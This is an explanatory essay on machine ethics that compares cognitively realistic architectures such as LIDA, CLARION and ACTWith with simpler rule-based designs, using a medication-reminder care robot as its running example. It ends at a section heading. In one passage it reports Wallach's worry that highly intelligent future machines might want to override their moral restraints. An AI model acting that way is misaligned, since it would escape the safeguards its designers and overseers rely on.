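# Do cognitively realistic architectures help or hinder the design of artificial agents that act morally?

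## What does it mean for an artificial moral agent to be cognitively realistic?

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. It may be a robot or exist only as software. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build such machines, disagree about how closely they should resemble human minds. Some hold that moral competence arises from emotion, memory, attention and the rest of human mental life, so a machine designed without these will be a poor moral agent. Others prefer a much simpler design, such as a list of rules or a procedure for weighing duties, with a known function and parts that an engineer can inspect. Social scientists who build simulated societies similarly disagree about how much psychology to give their simulated people.

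An artificial moral agent, in the sense used here, need not be conscious or be held responsible for what it does. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) postponed the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and described the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. They disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but thought the work could go ahead regardless. To show why such agents might be wanted, they describe how Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel with a credit card he had not used along the way. He found that the card company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious, and a human employee removed the flag after hearing his story. The stakes were low in this case, but an automated medical system could refuse someone an operation in much the same way.

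A case from care work falls somewhere between the two. A home-care robot must remind a patient to take a medicine, but the patient refuses. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again later, or notify a nurse. The case does not specify what the medicine treats or why the patient refuses. An article in Yale Scientific uses a refusal like this as an example of a situation that designers can foresee and can directly program the robot to handle as they want. The difficulty begins when the robot has more freedom and meets situations its designers did not foresee.

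### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by the role of ethics in them. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can make such judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

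Moor recommended that research target explicit agents, because implicit agents are too limited to settle for and full agents are too ambitious a goal for now. Two years earlier, however, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The care robot illustrates this. A timer that repeats its alarm twice and then dials the nurse is an implicit agent. If its designers add conditions for patients who have given a reason, medicines that can wait, and patients who are confused, at some point the device is processing ethical information about a variety of situations, as an explicit agent does. The typology is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

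Moor described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. This is a fairly weak requirement on the machine's internal workings. The robot must handle the refusal as a moral matter, but it need not do so through anything like human thought.

### Architectures, and which of them are cognitive

An agent's architecture consists of its fixed parts, such as perception, memory and action selection, and the way they work together. The care robot's knowledge of its patient will change from day to day, but the parts that recognise a refusal, store the dosing schedule and select one of the three options stay the same. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) gives a reason to think about ethics at this level: moral decision making has to interact with planning, execution and task management while a situation unfolds, so a separate module that passes moral verdicts is not enough. A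 robot might correctly judge that it should ask again after lunch and still fail to do so if it cannot keep a reminder until then.

A cognitive architecture is an agent architecture that is also a theory of how the human mind is organised. The best-known examples are ACT-R, Soar, CLARION and LIDA. One definition in *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023) describes a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together yield a mind, natural or artificial. An architecture can therefore run well as software and still be wrong about how people think.

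In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) examined 84 of an estimated three hundred or so cognitive architectures and found that most surveys count any general blueprint for intelligence as one. They contrast this with the stricter view of Ron Sun, the developer of CLARION, who holds that a psychologically based architecture must model the processes underlying human behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The dispute about moral agents only makes sense on something like Sun's view, since otherwise almost any elaborate robot would count as cognitively realistic.

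Kotseruba and Tsotsos also warn against confusing an architecture with the agents built on it. An agent often has only some of the abilities claimed for the architecture, and it may have others that its programmers added by hand. For example, Rosie, an agent built on Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, which Soar lacks. So if a moral agent built on a cognitive architecture does well, this may be partly due to components unrelated to the architecture's theory of the mind.

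### The same answer by different steps

An agent has *behavioural realism* if its outputs match what people do or say in the same situations. It has *process realism* if it reaches those outputs by steps like those of the human mind. "Cognitively realistic" ordinarily refers to process realism.

Two care robots might both respond to the refusal by reminding the patient again later, and an observer in the room could not tell them apart, even though they choose that response in different ways. One has met many refusals, and a later reminder has usually worked, so it now assigns that action a high value and selects it. The other uses a model of causes and effects to predict the probable result of each of the three options, then picks the option with the best result.

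The contrast comes from research on learning. Computational neuroscientists distinguish between two algorithms. One attaches value to actions directly from past experience, and the other derives value from an internal causal model. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, based a dual-system account of human moral judgment on this distinction. If that account is right, people have both systems, and each of the two robots copies only one of them.

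The two robots behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the patient moves to a new medicine for which a late dose is worse than a missed one. The robot with the causal model can change its choice as soon as this fact enters its model, while the robot that relies on past success will keep issuing late reminders until enough of them have turned out badly. Similar behaviour in familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that two robots make decisions in the same way. In principle, a long enough table of situations and responses could reproduce any planner's outward behaviour, although writing and storing it might take an enormous amount of work.

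An agent's mistakes are better evidence of cognitive realism than its correct answers. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, a system that aims at human-like thought should make the errors people typically make in similar situations, whereas a system that aims at rational thought should reach consistent and correct conclusions whatever the task. A psychologist would count the human errors as part of what a good model gets right, but they may be a defect for a patient affected by the agent's decisions.

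### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Machine ethicists more often classify designs by where the moral standards come from. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe a top-down design as one that starts from an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative or Asimov's laws of robotics, and finds algorithms to apply it. A bottom-up design may set a goal or a standard, but the agent acquires the means of meeting it through learning, development or simulated evolution. A hybrid combines the two and has to specify how they interact. For example, a top-down care robot might apply a principle about respecting refusals, a bottom-up one might learn from a record of how good nurses responded to them, and a hybrid might learn in the same way while fixed principles limit what it may do. *Integrating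 Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a hybrid that adds a reasoning unit to a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards. The unit infers the agent's moral obligations, and the design aims to keep the agent's behaviour in line with them. None of these labels determines whether a design is cognitively realistic. Simulated evolution, for instance, is bottom-up but looks nothing like the way a child learns to be considerate.

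### What "simple" can mean

The alternative to a cognitively realistic agent is a simpler one with few mechanisms, chosen to suit the task rather than to resemble the mind. Its defenders want a *functional agent*, one that does its job reliably in the setting it was built for. But people who praise simplicity may mean few mechanisms, little computation, easily explained decisions, or easily checked behaviour, and a design can have one of these without the others.

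Utilitarianism is the obvious case of few mechanisms and enormous computation. The instruction to choose whatever produces the most welfare fits in a line, yet Allen and colleagues point out that principles of this sort appear to be computationally intractable, because the consequences of an action have essentially no limit. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give the problem a mathematical form. They represent a moral situation as a graph *G*, with a set *V* of points for the beings or groups that matter morally and a set *E* of arrows for the direct influence of one on another. The ideal value of a course of action α in a world ω is

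M(α, ω) = Σ γᵗ U(s(t)), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … without end.

Here s(t) is the state of everyone at step t, and U is the welfare in that state, with a term for each being and a term for each pair that interacts. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. No finite agent can evaluate the whole sum by inspecting every step, so it has to limit breadth or depth. Depth is the number of steps H that the agent looks ahead. Kanwal and colleagues define breadth as b(G) = |V| + |E|, the number of points plus the number of arrows, and call the expected loss from limiting breadth or depth moral regret.

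The amount an agent must represent and compare grows quickly even in small cases. If the care robot considers the patient, the nurse and a relative, and each can influence each of the others, there are three points and six arrows, a breadth of 9. Adding one more person raises it to 16. If the robot faced its three options at each of ten successive moments, it would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to compare. Simplifying the representation has moral drawbacks, because in this framework an agent must treat alike all the beings it has grouped together. A robot that represented several patients as a single group could not respond differently to two patients' refusals, however different their reasons. The framework is theoretical and includes no measurements of actual machines, but it shows that a principle that is short to state can take a lot of computation to apply.

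Explaining an agent's decisions is also different from checking the agent. An explanation gives the reasons for one choice after it is made, while a check establishes beforehand how the agent will behave across many cases. A robot with two thousand if-then rules may be easy to explain, because an engineer can point to the rule that fired, but hard to check, because nobody knows how all the rules will combine. A neural network that maps each situation straight to an action has few kinds of mechanism and answers quickly, but its choices may still be very hard to explain. A robot that notified the nurse at every refusal would be simple in all these ways, but that alone would not make it a good carer.

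### Acting well, judging as people judge, explaining people

Researchers build moral agents for at least three purposes, and each requires different evidence of success. If the aim is to *act well*, the robot must respond to the refusal in a morally acceptable way. If the aim is to *judge as people judge*, its verdict must match those of actual people, even if those verdicts are unwise. If the aim is to *explain how people behave*, the model must show what produces the behaviour. That behaviour might be one person's, or it might be a group-level pattern that results from an agent-based social simulation, a computer model in which many simulated individuals interact.

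MoralDM belongs under the second aim. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) built it to model psychological findings about utilitarian reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and deontological reasoning, which follows duties and prohibitions. A program like this succeeds when it reproduces the findings, whether or not the people in the experiments judged rightly.

Judging as people do can also be treated as a test of acting well. In the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and colleagues describe, an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance. One problem they report is that matching humans may be too low a standard. A machine that behaved noticeably better than people would also fail, because the interrogator could tell it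 apart from them. Moor preferred to ask a robot for its justifications, because humans often disagree about the right decision. This avoids using human verdicts as the standard, but a persuasive justification need not describe the steps that led to the choice.

Some work deliberately ties the purposes together. *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality*, which presents a model of conscience called ACTWith, holds that an artificial agent must satisfy people's untutored intuitions to be properly regarded as moral, at least by the general population. This is plausible as a claim about public acceptance but much weaker as a standard for acting well, because untutored intuitions conflict with one another and have often been wrong.

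Process realism can serve one of these aims and harm another. Kanwal and colleagues cite experiments in which adults under mental load judged more like young children, giving more weight to an action's outcome and less to the intention behind it. A model meant to explain people should show the same shift when its resources run short. But nobody would want the care robot to give less weight to what the patient meant because it was busy with another task. Kanwal and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general, that a system that directly imitates human judgments risks reproducing the limits behind them. Conversely, a program could predict human verdicts very well from statistical regularities alone without explaining why people reach them.

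Human psychology may be relevant to acting well. Allen and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how much good moral judgment depends on things like appropriate emotional reactions, so a designer who ignores psychology has taken a side on an open question. They are replying to philosophers who complain that psychology confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, say that agents in constrained domains may need few or none of the human faculties beyond reasoning, while agents that deal with people in social contexts will need a range of them. The care robot fits both descriptions, since it has one narrow duty but carries it out in conversation with a person who has just refused.

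Even the leading advocates of a humanlike design accept that other designs could work. In presenting LIDA, an architecture in which pieces of information compete for the agent's attention, Wallach and colleagues grant that a machine could reach comparable performance without human mechanisms. They add that human cognition is the only model currently available for moral decision making. Moor argued that a robot could do ethics without consciousness, and compared it to a chess program, which plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. The comparison is fair up to a point, but chess has an agreed test of success, and Allen and colleagues observe that moral behaviour has no clear task specification. An engineer who sets the human model aside therefore still has to decide what counts as good performance for the robot.

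## Why might an agent need a humanlike mind to act morally?

Researchers who want to model moral agents on the human mind give four main arguments: people are the only proven moral decision makers, a moral choice draws on many mental abilities at once, an agent has to understand people and make sense to them, and full autonomy requires humanlike agency. Such arguments might show that no other design could work, or only that the human mind is a sensible starting point, which is a much weaker claim.

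### The only working example

Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen, who adapted the LIDA architecture to moral decisions, rely on an argument from example:

1. A machine that has to cope with unforeseen moral situations needs a broad competence that nobody knows how to specify from scratch.
2. Human cognition is the only model now available for moral decision making.
3. Designers who cannot specify a competence from scratch do best to imitate a working example of it.
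4. So designers should base the machine on the best current theory of human cognition.

Wallach and colleagues explicitly state only the premise about human cognition, and they note that some animals also show higher-order cognition and helpful social behaviour. The rest of the argument is implicit in their approach. Writing in 2010, they said that no computer system could yet make sophisticated moral decisions, and they had modest hopes for an agent based on LIDA. It might fall short of ethical ideals and follow no moral theory perfectly, but it would be meant to consider as much morally relevant information as it could in the time available.

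A working example proves that a design is sufficient for a job but not that it is necessary, as Wallach and colleagues concede for general intelligence. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach likewise concedes that a robot need not simulate human moral decision making, although people will judge it by its sensitivity to the considerations that inform human choices. He suggests that machines might be more moral than people, since they could compare more options and need not have the desires, prejudices and fears that lead people astray. But he also allows that human moral decision making may depend on something essential that nobody can simulate in a robot.

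The example is also harder to copy than it looks, because it is a whole person, with a body, an upbringing and other people who object when she behaves badly. A cognitive architecture reproduces only what some theory of the mind describes, so if the theory leaves out something that matters, the architecture may fail where the person succeeds. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* makes a similar complaint. The reviewer grants that human ethics is the ethics people know best, but replies that they know very little about how to construct it. Researchers still dispute the roles of biological and social evolution in producing it.

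The reviewer also thinks that human ethics is the wrong model for many machines. It is general-purpose, whereas a morality for one special-purpose robot may be much easier to build. Human ethics also treats all moral agents as equals, while robots are expendable. A soldier can appeal to a right of self-defence that might weigh against the danger to a civilian, but a military robot has no such right. The reviewer would rather designers learned from lesser moral agents such as dogs, which people trust to follow some rules despite some temptations, while the owner remains responsible. The care robot fits this description fairly well. If a patient threw a cup at it, nobody would think it had a right to defend itself at her expense.

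In *Ethics for Robots*, Derek Leben offers a more general alternative, which is to evaluate moral algorithms by how well they solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms. On his account, human moral psychology evolved to solve that problem, and engineers should work on the problem directly instead of simulating the psychology, though they may learn from it. Anyone who accepts this account of what morality is for can judge a design by an independent standard, which makes the human example much less important. Those who doubt it still lack such a standard, so human judgment remains the main evidence of what good performance looks like. The argument from example is therefore strongest where people disagree about the purpose of morality. Even there, it supports studying the human mind first but does not show that an agent needs a humanlike one.

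### Many faculties at once

Wallach's other argument begins with what goes into a moral choice:

1. Good moral choices depend on many faculties working together, including perception, memory, emotion and an understanding of other people.
2. The same faculties do most of the agent's ordinary work.
3. A separate ethics component, added at the end, could not make up for faculties that the rest of the agent lacked.
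4. So moral competence has to come from the design of the whole agent.

Wallach observes that moral reasoning in daily life depends on a vast store of knowledge and experience, on emotion and conscience, and on an understanding of what other people believe, want and intend. Unconscious processes often drive the response as well. Philosophers commonly treat moral decision making as reasoning, and they can take the rest for granted because the people they write about already have it, but an engineer has to build it piece by piece.

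When a patient refuses her medicine, a care robot has to recognize her words and notice whether she looks frightened or merely busy. It has to remember that she took the same pill yesterday without complaint, and consider that she may have mistaken it for a different pill. None of these abilities is specifically moral. Wallach and colleagues conclude that general cognitive processes support moral cognition, though they allow that some kinds of moral decision may need further mechanisms.

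Another of Wallach's reasons for objecting to moral "add-ons" is that highly intelligent future machines might want to override their restraints. He therefore wants moral propensities in the foundations of the system, presumably because an add-on would be easier to remove. This security concern would apply equally to a machine whose mind was nothing like a human one.

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, reach the same conclusion from Aristotle. Virtue ethics is mainly concerned with an agent's character, which the agent acquires through habit and experience. They read Aristotle as saying that virtue is the excellent use of one's whole cognitive apparatus, so it makes little sense to treat it as a separate function. They therefore doubt that anyone could develop an ethics module and add it to a finished system. They cite the neuroscientist Joshua Greene's view that the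 brain has no dedicated circuit for morality.

One proposal is to build a moral machine in two steps. Engineers would first construct a cognitive architecture with an innate capacity to form dispositions, then put it in an environment where it can acquire good ones through reinforcement learning. The moral reward would have three sources: other people's reactions, the machine's own reflection on its actions, and its observation of moral exemplars. A care robot trained this way might learn from the patient's annoyance, from reviewing the day's refusals, and from watching a good nurse.

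Both versions give good reasons for integrating moral decision making with the rest of the agent, but neither shows that the agent must therefore have a humanlike mind. An agent could combine perception, memory, prediction and a model of other people in a way that does not resemble human psychology. The brain has no moral circuit, but this constrains machines only if they have to copy people, which the argument from example failed to show. Berberich and Diepold deny that only humans can act morally. They also accept a moral Turing test as a practical criterion, and a machine could pass one without human mental processes.

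The case against modules also needs narrowing, because it is strongest against an ethics module that contains all of an agent's moral competence. Such a module looks hopeless, since it would need its own perception, memory and knowledge of people. A component that relies on other parts for these things is much more plausible, just as a court is a separate institution with its own job even though it depends on police, witnesses and interpreters. The component might compare the robot's options with its duties after other parts had worked out what the patient meant. The reinforcement learning design with an added reasoning unit, described earlier, attempts something like this. Wallach and colleagues even count modularity among the advantages of the comprehensive cognitive models they favour, because designers can add capabilities as needed. They say that only building such systems will show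 how well the modules fit together.

If moral competence does depend on many faculties, it is unclear what to expect of a machine that has only some of them. In an interview printed in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said that a chief aim of *Moral Machines* was to start a discussion about whether machines with part of the capacity for moral decision making would be better than machines with no moral sensitivity. The answer probably depends on which part the machine has. A care robot that could recognise distress but not weigh it against anything might give up whenever the patient frowned, and she would miss medicine she needed. But a robot that could only recognise a possible overdose and stop would be an improvement on a plain dispenser. Wallach and colleagues likewise say that an agent without empathy may respond badly to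 some moral challenges, but that not every challenge calls for empathy. The argument from many faculties therefore has little force against a narrow machine that does one thing safely.

### Understanding people and being understood

An agent that works among people has to anticipate how they will judge its actions and give reasons they can follow. Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, argue that psychology therefore has a place in machine ethics. They say that any machine that makes moral judgments must use concepts such as free will, personhood and moral agency. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of these concepts, and Bello and Bringsjord expect no agreement soon. Ordinary people use the concepts anyway, in ways that may depend on how the human mind is organised. Bello and Bringsjord conclude that machine ethicists should make their theories consistent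 with the evidence on human moral cognition and study everyday moral concepts through computational models of the mind, rather than assume an ideally rational actor, as is common in philosophical ethics. They see no hope of building a machine that always does the right thing according to some general ethic and also explains itself in terms a human partner could understand.

Bello and Bringsjord tried out their approach on people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. Suppose a man sneezes and knocks over a vase. Whether he broke it depends partly on what counts as him. He broke it if he is his whole body, but the sneeze broke it if he is only the part of his mind that makes choices. He could also be identified with all his psychological states. People answer such questions differently, and they wanted to explain why.

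They hypothesised that much of it comes from an interplay between mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and want, and the way the mind organises its concepts. They took an existing computational model of mindreading and added constraints from Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory of psychological distance, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are further from them in time, space or social relation. The theory suggests that a distant observer might see one man who broke the vase, while someone who considered him in more detail might separate his choices from his reflexes.

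Bello and Bringsjord take their initial results to suggest that studying the folk concepts behind moral intuitions can enrich the understanding of cognitive architecture and give researchers a more systematic way to interpret the data. Their work helps explain how people make moral judgments, but it does not test whether an agent with such a model would treat anyone better.

If the model is right, a care robot could use it to predict that a patient's daughter abroad and the nurse at the bedside will assign blame differently for a missed dose. But that would not mean the robot should assign blame according to its own distance from the event. A robot can represent how people think without thinking that way itself, so the argument still needs to show why it should.

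Simulation is the most plausible reason to think that an agent must have a humanlike mind in order to model one. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position and seeing what they would feel or decide. Others hold that people rely on general knowledge about how minds work. A machine that used general knowledge could represent a patient's fear of a pill without being able to fear anything. A machine that used simulation would need something close to human mental machinery, but it could use that machinery only for predicting the patient and choose its own actions in another way. An agent can therefore model a human mind without deciding what to do by human processes. A humanlike agent might still have a practical advantage, because it could use the same mechanisms for both decision and prediction.

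Ron Sun, who developed CLARION, argues that machines need humanlike motivation, emotion and personality of their own, not just representations of human motives, to become full partners to people. People could interpret such a machine using the understanding of minds they already have, and it could better anticipate their needs. Sun also thinks that real trust depends on similar motives, and he considers the trust people place in a robotic vacuum cleaner much more limited. Human motives evolved while groups struggled to survive, and they include affiliation with others and adherence to social norms as well as power and achievement. Sun answers the objection that no machine has lost a parent or had a heart attack by saying that many young people have not either, and nobody distrusts them for that reason.

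Shared motives probably make behaviour easier to predict, but a predictable agent may still be untrustworthy. CLARION's basic drives include dominance and power, and people often become more wary of one another when they recognise a desire for power. People also seem able to trust an agent with rather different motives. A blind person relies on a guide dog in traffic, although Sun could answer that the dog at least shares the human need for affiliation. An agent that understands people's emotions can also use that understanding in ways they would reject. Sun lists monitoring and regulating people's emotions and motives among the uses of humanlike machines, but a patient might not want that from a robot trying to get her to take a pill.

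Berberich and Diepold give another reason to expect people to prefer humanlike moral behaviour: the *uncanny valley*, the unease people feel at a machine that closely but imperfectly resembles a human. They extend the idea from appearance to behaviour, and predict that people will reject machines that act almost human but show no moral consideration. But they attribute the unease to a mismatch between a machine's appearance and its behaviour, and note that industrial robots and vacuum cleaners cause none because the two match. A designer could therefore avoid the problem by making a care robot that looks and acts like an appliance but still treats people considerately.

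In *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, Bickley and Torgler (2022) are mainly concerned with whether people can understand an AI system's decisions. They object that many AI systems are black boxes, so when one makes a bad choice, nobody can tell why or how to prevent another. People have reasons and intentions for what they do, expect the same of others, and will come to expect it of AI. A cognitive architecture has separate subsystems for setting values and goals, planning, deliberating and acting. Bickley and Torgler think this would help people trace a decision, discuss it in terms that non-specialists understand, and assign credit or blame. If the care robot failed to call the nurse, an investigator might find that it had set the right goal but planned badly, or that it had given too little weight to the patient's safety.

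This is an advantage over a system with no identifiable parts, but it comes from the division of labour, so a planner with an explicit list of goals has it too, whether or not people plan in the same way. Human minds are not especially transparent. Wallach and colleagues cite considerable research indicating that much moral behaviour arises from unconscious judgments. Each of CLARION's subsystems also has a lower level of implicit knowledge that is not directly accessible to consciousness. An agent faithful to human psychology might therefore be unable to report why it acted, and its engineers would have to inspect the implicit level from outside, much as they inspect other learned systems.

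Designers can also use moral psychology without building it into the agent. *Computational ethics* (2022) recommends studying human moral decision making as one input to the ethics of AI. It proposes a computational version of *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting considered judgments about cases and general principles until they cohere. Human judgments then help set the standard the machine has to meet, but designers remain free to choose the mechanism. This approach meets much of Bello and Bringsjord's call for evidence about people, but not Sun's requirement that the machine have motives of its own.

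### Full autonomy and White's model of conscience

The philosopher Jeffrey White, in *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, defends the most demanding position of all. His argument is roughly this:

1. The ultimate goal of research into computational intelligence is a fully embodied and fully autonomous agent.
2. Such an agent must be able to act morally.
3. To cooperate with people it must act by the human standards of its designers, which means that it must be "more alike than unlike us".
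4. So researchers should work out the architecture of human moral agency and build agents on it.

White argues that even morally superior machines would have to resemble people in order to cooperate with them. He is responding to Eric Dietrich, who thinks that the bad in human beings outweighs the good and that people should replace themselves with machines that implement only what is good about humanity. White also objects that nobody has yet explained moral superiority in terms a computer could use. He criticises Moor's four kinds of ethical machine on similar grounds. Moor takes human agency as the standard, but White doubts that, without a computational account of that agency, anyone can say that an explicit agent, or even an implicit one, contains no portion of humanity.

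White tries to supply the missing account with ACTWith, which he presents in *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality* as a minimum architecture for artificial morality. Top-down designers start from a moral theory, whereas White wants to specify the architecture first and see what moral framework arises when it works properly. He started from CLARION and kept its two levels. The name ACTWith stands for "As-if" and "Coming to Terms With" and has no deliberate connection with ACT-R. An agent uses the lower, affective level to feel *as if* it were in a situation, and the upper, rational level to *come to terms with* the situation by defining it in light of what it has felt.

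Each level can be open or closed, which gives four modes. White derives closing from disgust and opening from mirroring, the capacity to reproduce another's feelings and possible actions in oneself. He illustrates each mode with the personality of someone who habitually stays in it.

| Feeling as if | Coming to terms | What the agent does | As a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | Feels for the other, but understands the situation only from its own past | Warm but "flaky" |
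| Open | Open | Feels for the other and learns how the other sees the situation | The saint |
| Closed | Open | Seeks an explanation without sharing the feeling | Cold and calculating |
| Closed | Closed | Acts or reflects on what it already has | The psychopath |

A working conscience passes repeatedly through all four modes in the order of the table, which White compares to the beating of a heart. In his main example, someone walking down an icy street comes upon a sick man in wet rags, sitting over a steaming manhole cover to keep warm. If the walker is to open to him, he first has to overcome disgust. He then feels something of the man's distress but interprets it from his own experience. Next he comes to see the situation as the man does, perhaps by talking to him. He feels the difference between the man's situation and his own, and revises his understanding. Finally he closes, and either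 acts, for instance by giving the man some money, or reflects and opens again to learn more. Complete closure is a psychopath's permanent habit, but it is also a necessary phase of this cycle, because an agent that never closed would never act.

White regards conscience as an extension of *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps itself stable. An organism that can compare how different situations feel will seek some and avoid others, and it carries what it learns from each cycle into the next. He thinks a moral framework much like Kant's emerges from this process. He matches disgust to the repugnance of a maxim that could not become a universal law, and mirroring to the reverence that leads a person to emulate someone better. He rewrites Kant's categorical imperative as three rules: do not become an object of self-disgust, become an object of reverence, and do not put others into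 situations you would not seek for yourself.

One problem with the model is that it describes immoral agents equally well. In White's alternative ending, the walker closes to the sick man in disgust and opens to his own past or future, perhaps by remembering a trip to Disney World. The cycle continues uninterrupted while he walks by. White accepts that, strictly speaking, nobody lacks a conscience, and that people who act badly just fail to use certain modes at morally appropriate times. But the model would then need a way to determine which times are appropriate. The three rules help only if the agent already finds the right things disgusting and admirable. Someone brought up to admire ruthlessness could satisfy the first two with a clear conscience, and White notes that following the third might lead an agent to break one of the others.

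A care robot built on ACTWith would face this difficulty whenever a patient refused a pill. It could open to the patient, learn that the pill makes her dizzy, compare her situation with its own and call the nurse, or it could just as easily close to her and attend to its schedule. Something other than the four modes, such as training, good examples or a rule, would have to determine which it did. The comparison would also mean little unless the robot had a situation of its own, with something to lose, which is partly why White wants agents with bodies. He left the implementation to future technology, so ACTWith is a proposal about what a conscience does and has no record of performance.

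In his later *Models of Moral Cognition* (2013), White cites two philosophers who distrust a morality based on feeling. Hastings Rashdall objected that one cannot rank conflicting moral emotions without considering the consequences of acting on them. Peter Singer holds that cognitive science may be most useful for identifying the judgments that people owe to evolution and culture, so that they can discard those judgments. A designer who agreed with Singer would study the human mind partly to learn what to leave out of an artificial agent. White suspects that progress depends on reconciling reason and emotion. ACTWith includes both, but cycling through both levels does not settle which should prevail when they disagree.

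Cooperation with people may well require an agent to respect human standards, but an agent can respect a standard without having the kind of mind that produced it, so the wider argument doesn't establish that the agent must be humanlike. White also allows designers to take the mechanisms for opening and closing from brains or from purely computational systems. An ACTWith agent could therefore resemble a human in its broad functions but differ greatly in its detailed processes.

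Machine ethics also probably doesn't have to aim at full autonomy. Moor thinks the field can make progress without settling whether robots could ever be full ethical agents. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) records a claim by Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu that machines already are artificial moral agents, which is hard to reconcile with a standard as high as White's. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recommends asking how much independence a job requires. Lifts raise no dilemmas about whom to hit, because their enclosed shafts keep people out of the way. Surgical robots can work under strict ethical constraints because a surgeon controls them in real time. The care robot can leave the hardest refusals to a nurse, who already has a human mind, as long as one is available to answer its call.

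## How would a humanlike architecture reach a moral decision?

Wallach, Franklin and Allen offer the most detailed proposal for a humanlike moral agent. They explain in much more detail than White how an agent built on LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) would get from perception to action. Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed LIDA from IDA, a working program that found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty.

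Wallach and colleagues organise their account around six questions. Where are the agent's values, and how does it learn them? How does it store rules, and what brings a rule to its attention? When does a quick response become a deliberation? What ends the deliberation? How can the agent try out a plan in imagination? How does it find out whether its choice worked, and learn from that? Their answers describe how feelings, rules and habits could all influence the same choice.

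### Global workspace theory

LIDA is a computational version of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain what consciousness does in human thinking. Baars describes the nervous system as many specialised processes running at the same time. They compete to put information into a shared space, the global workspace, which can handle only a limited amount at once. The winning information then goes out to all the other processes, any of which can help deal with the situation.

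*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) contrasts a workspace with a pairwise architecture, whose parts communicate directly with one another. In a pairwise care robot, news of a patient's refusal would reach the medical records only if an engineer had connected the speech recogniser to them. A workspace would send the news to every part of the robot, provided that the news won the competition to enter the workspace.

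Wallach and colleagues call the winning information conscious, but only in the functional sense that it is available throughout the system. LIDA's developers do not claim that the agent feels anything.

### One cognitive cycle

A LIDA agent repeats a short cycle of sensing, attending and acting. When a patient pushes away her pill, a care robot's cycle would go roughly like this:

1. *Sensing.* Detectors pick out simple features of the incoming sound and image, such as a raised voice or a moving hand.
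2. *Perceptual memory.* These features activate nodes in a network that represents objects, people, actions and feelings. Each node has a base-level activation, which reflects how useful it has been in the past, and a current activation, which reflects its relevance now. The nodes whose total passes a threshold make up what the robot perceives: the patient, the cup and a refusal.
3. *Recall of episodes.* The percept brings back associated events. The robot remembers that the patient took the same pill yesterday without complaint.
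4. *A model of the situation.* Small special-purpose programs, called codelets, combine the percept with these memories and with whatever remains of the previous model. The robot now represents the patient as refusing a pill that she normally accepts.
5. *Competition for attention.* Attention codelets each search the model for one sort of content and gather it into a coalition. The coalition with the highest activation wins.
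6. *Broadcast.* The content of the winning coalition goes out to the whole system. Its main destination is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions. A template specifies a context, an action and an expected result, with an activation that estimates how likely the action is to produce that result.
7. *Selection of one action.* Templates whose contexts match the broadcast become candidates, and the robot carries out one of them. The action may be internal, such as adding something to the model of the situation.

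Wallach and colleagues estimate that a cycle takes a person about 300 milliseconds and that people go through five to ten cycles a second. This rate is possible because cycles overlap. At ten a second, a new cycle starts every 100 milliseconds and three are in progress at any moment. Only the broadcasts and the selections of actions have to happen one at a time. Wallach and colleagues cite neuroscientific evidence consistent with such cycles but say that none of it is conclusive.

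In the LIDA model, people make nearly all their choices in a single cycle, including most moral ones. The conscious broadcast supplies the information, but the selection itself is unconscious. A driver who knows her route reads a street sign and turns left without thinking about whether to turn. LIDA also has an alarm mechanism that bypasses the workspace and works in under about 50 milliseconds, as when a driver brakes just as she becomes aware of danger. A care robot could use something similar to pull back its arm when a patient stumbles into it.

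### Feelings as values

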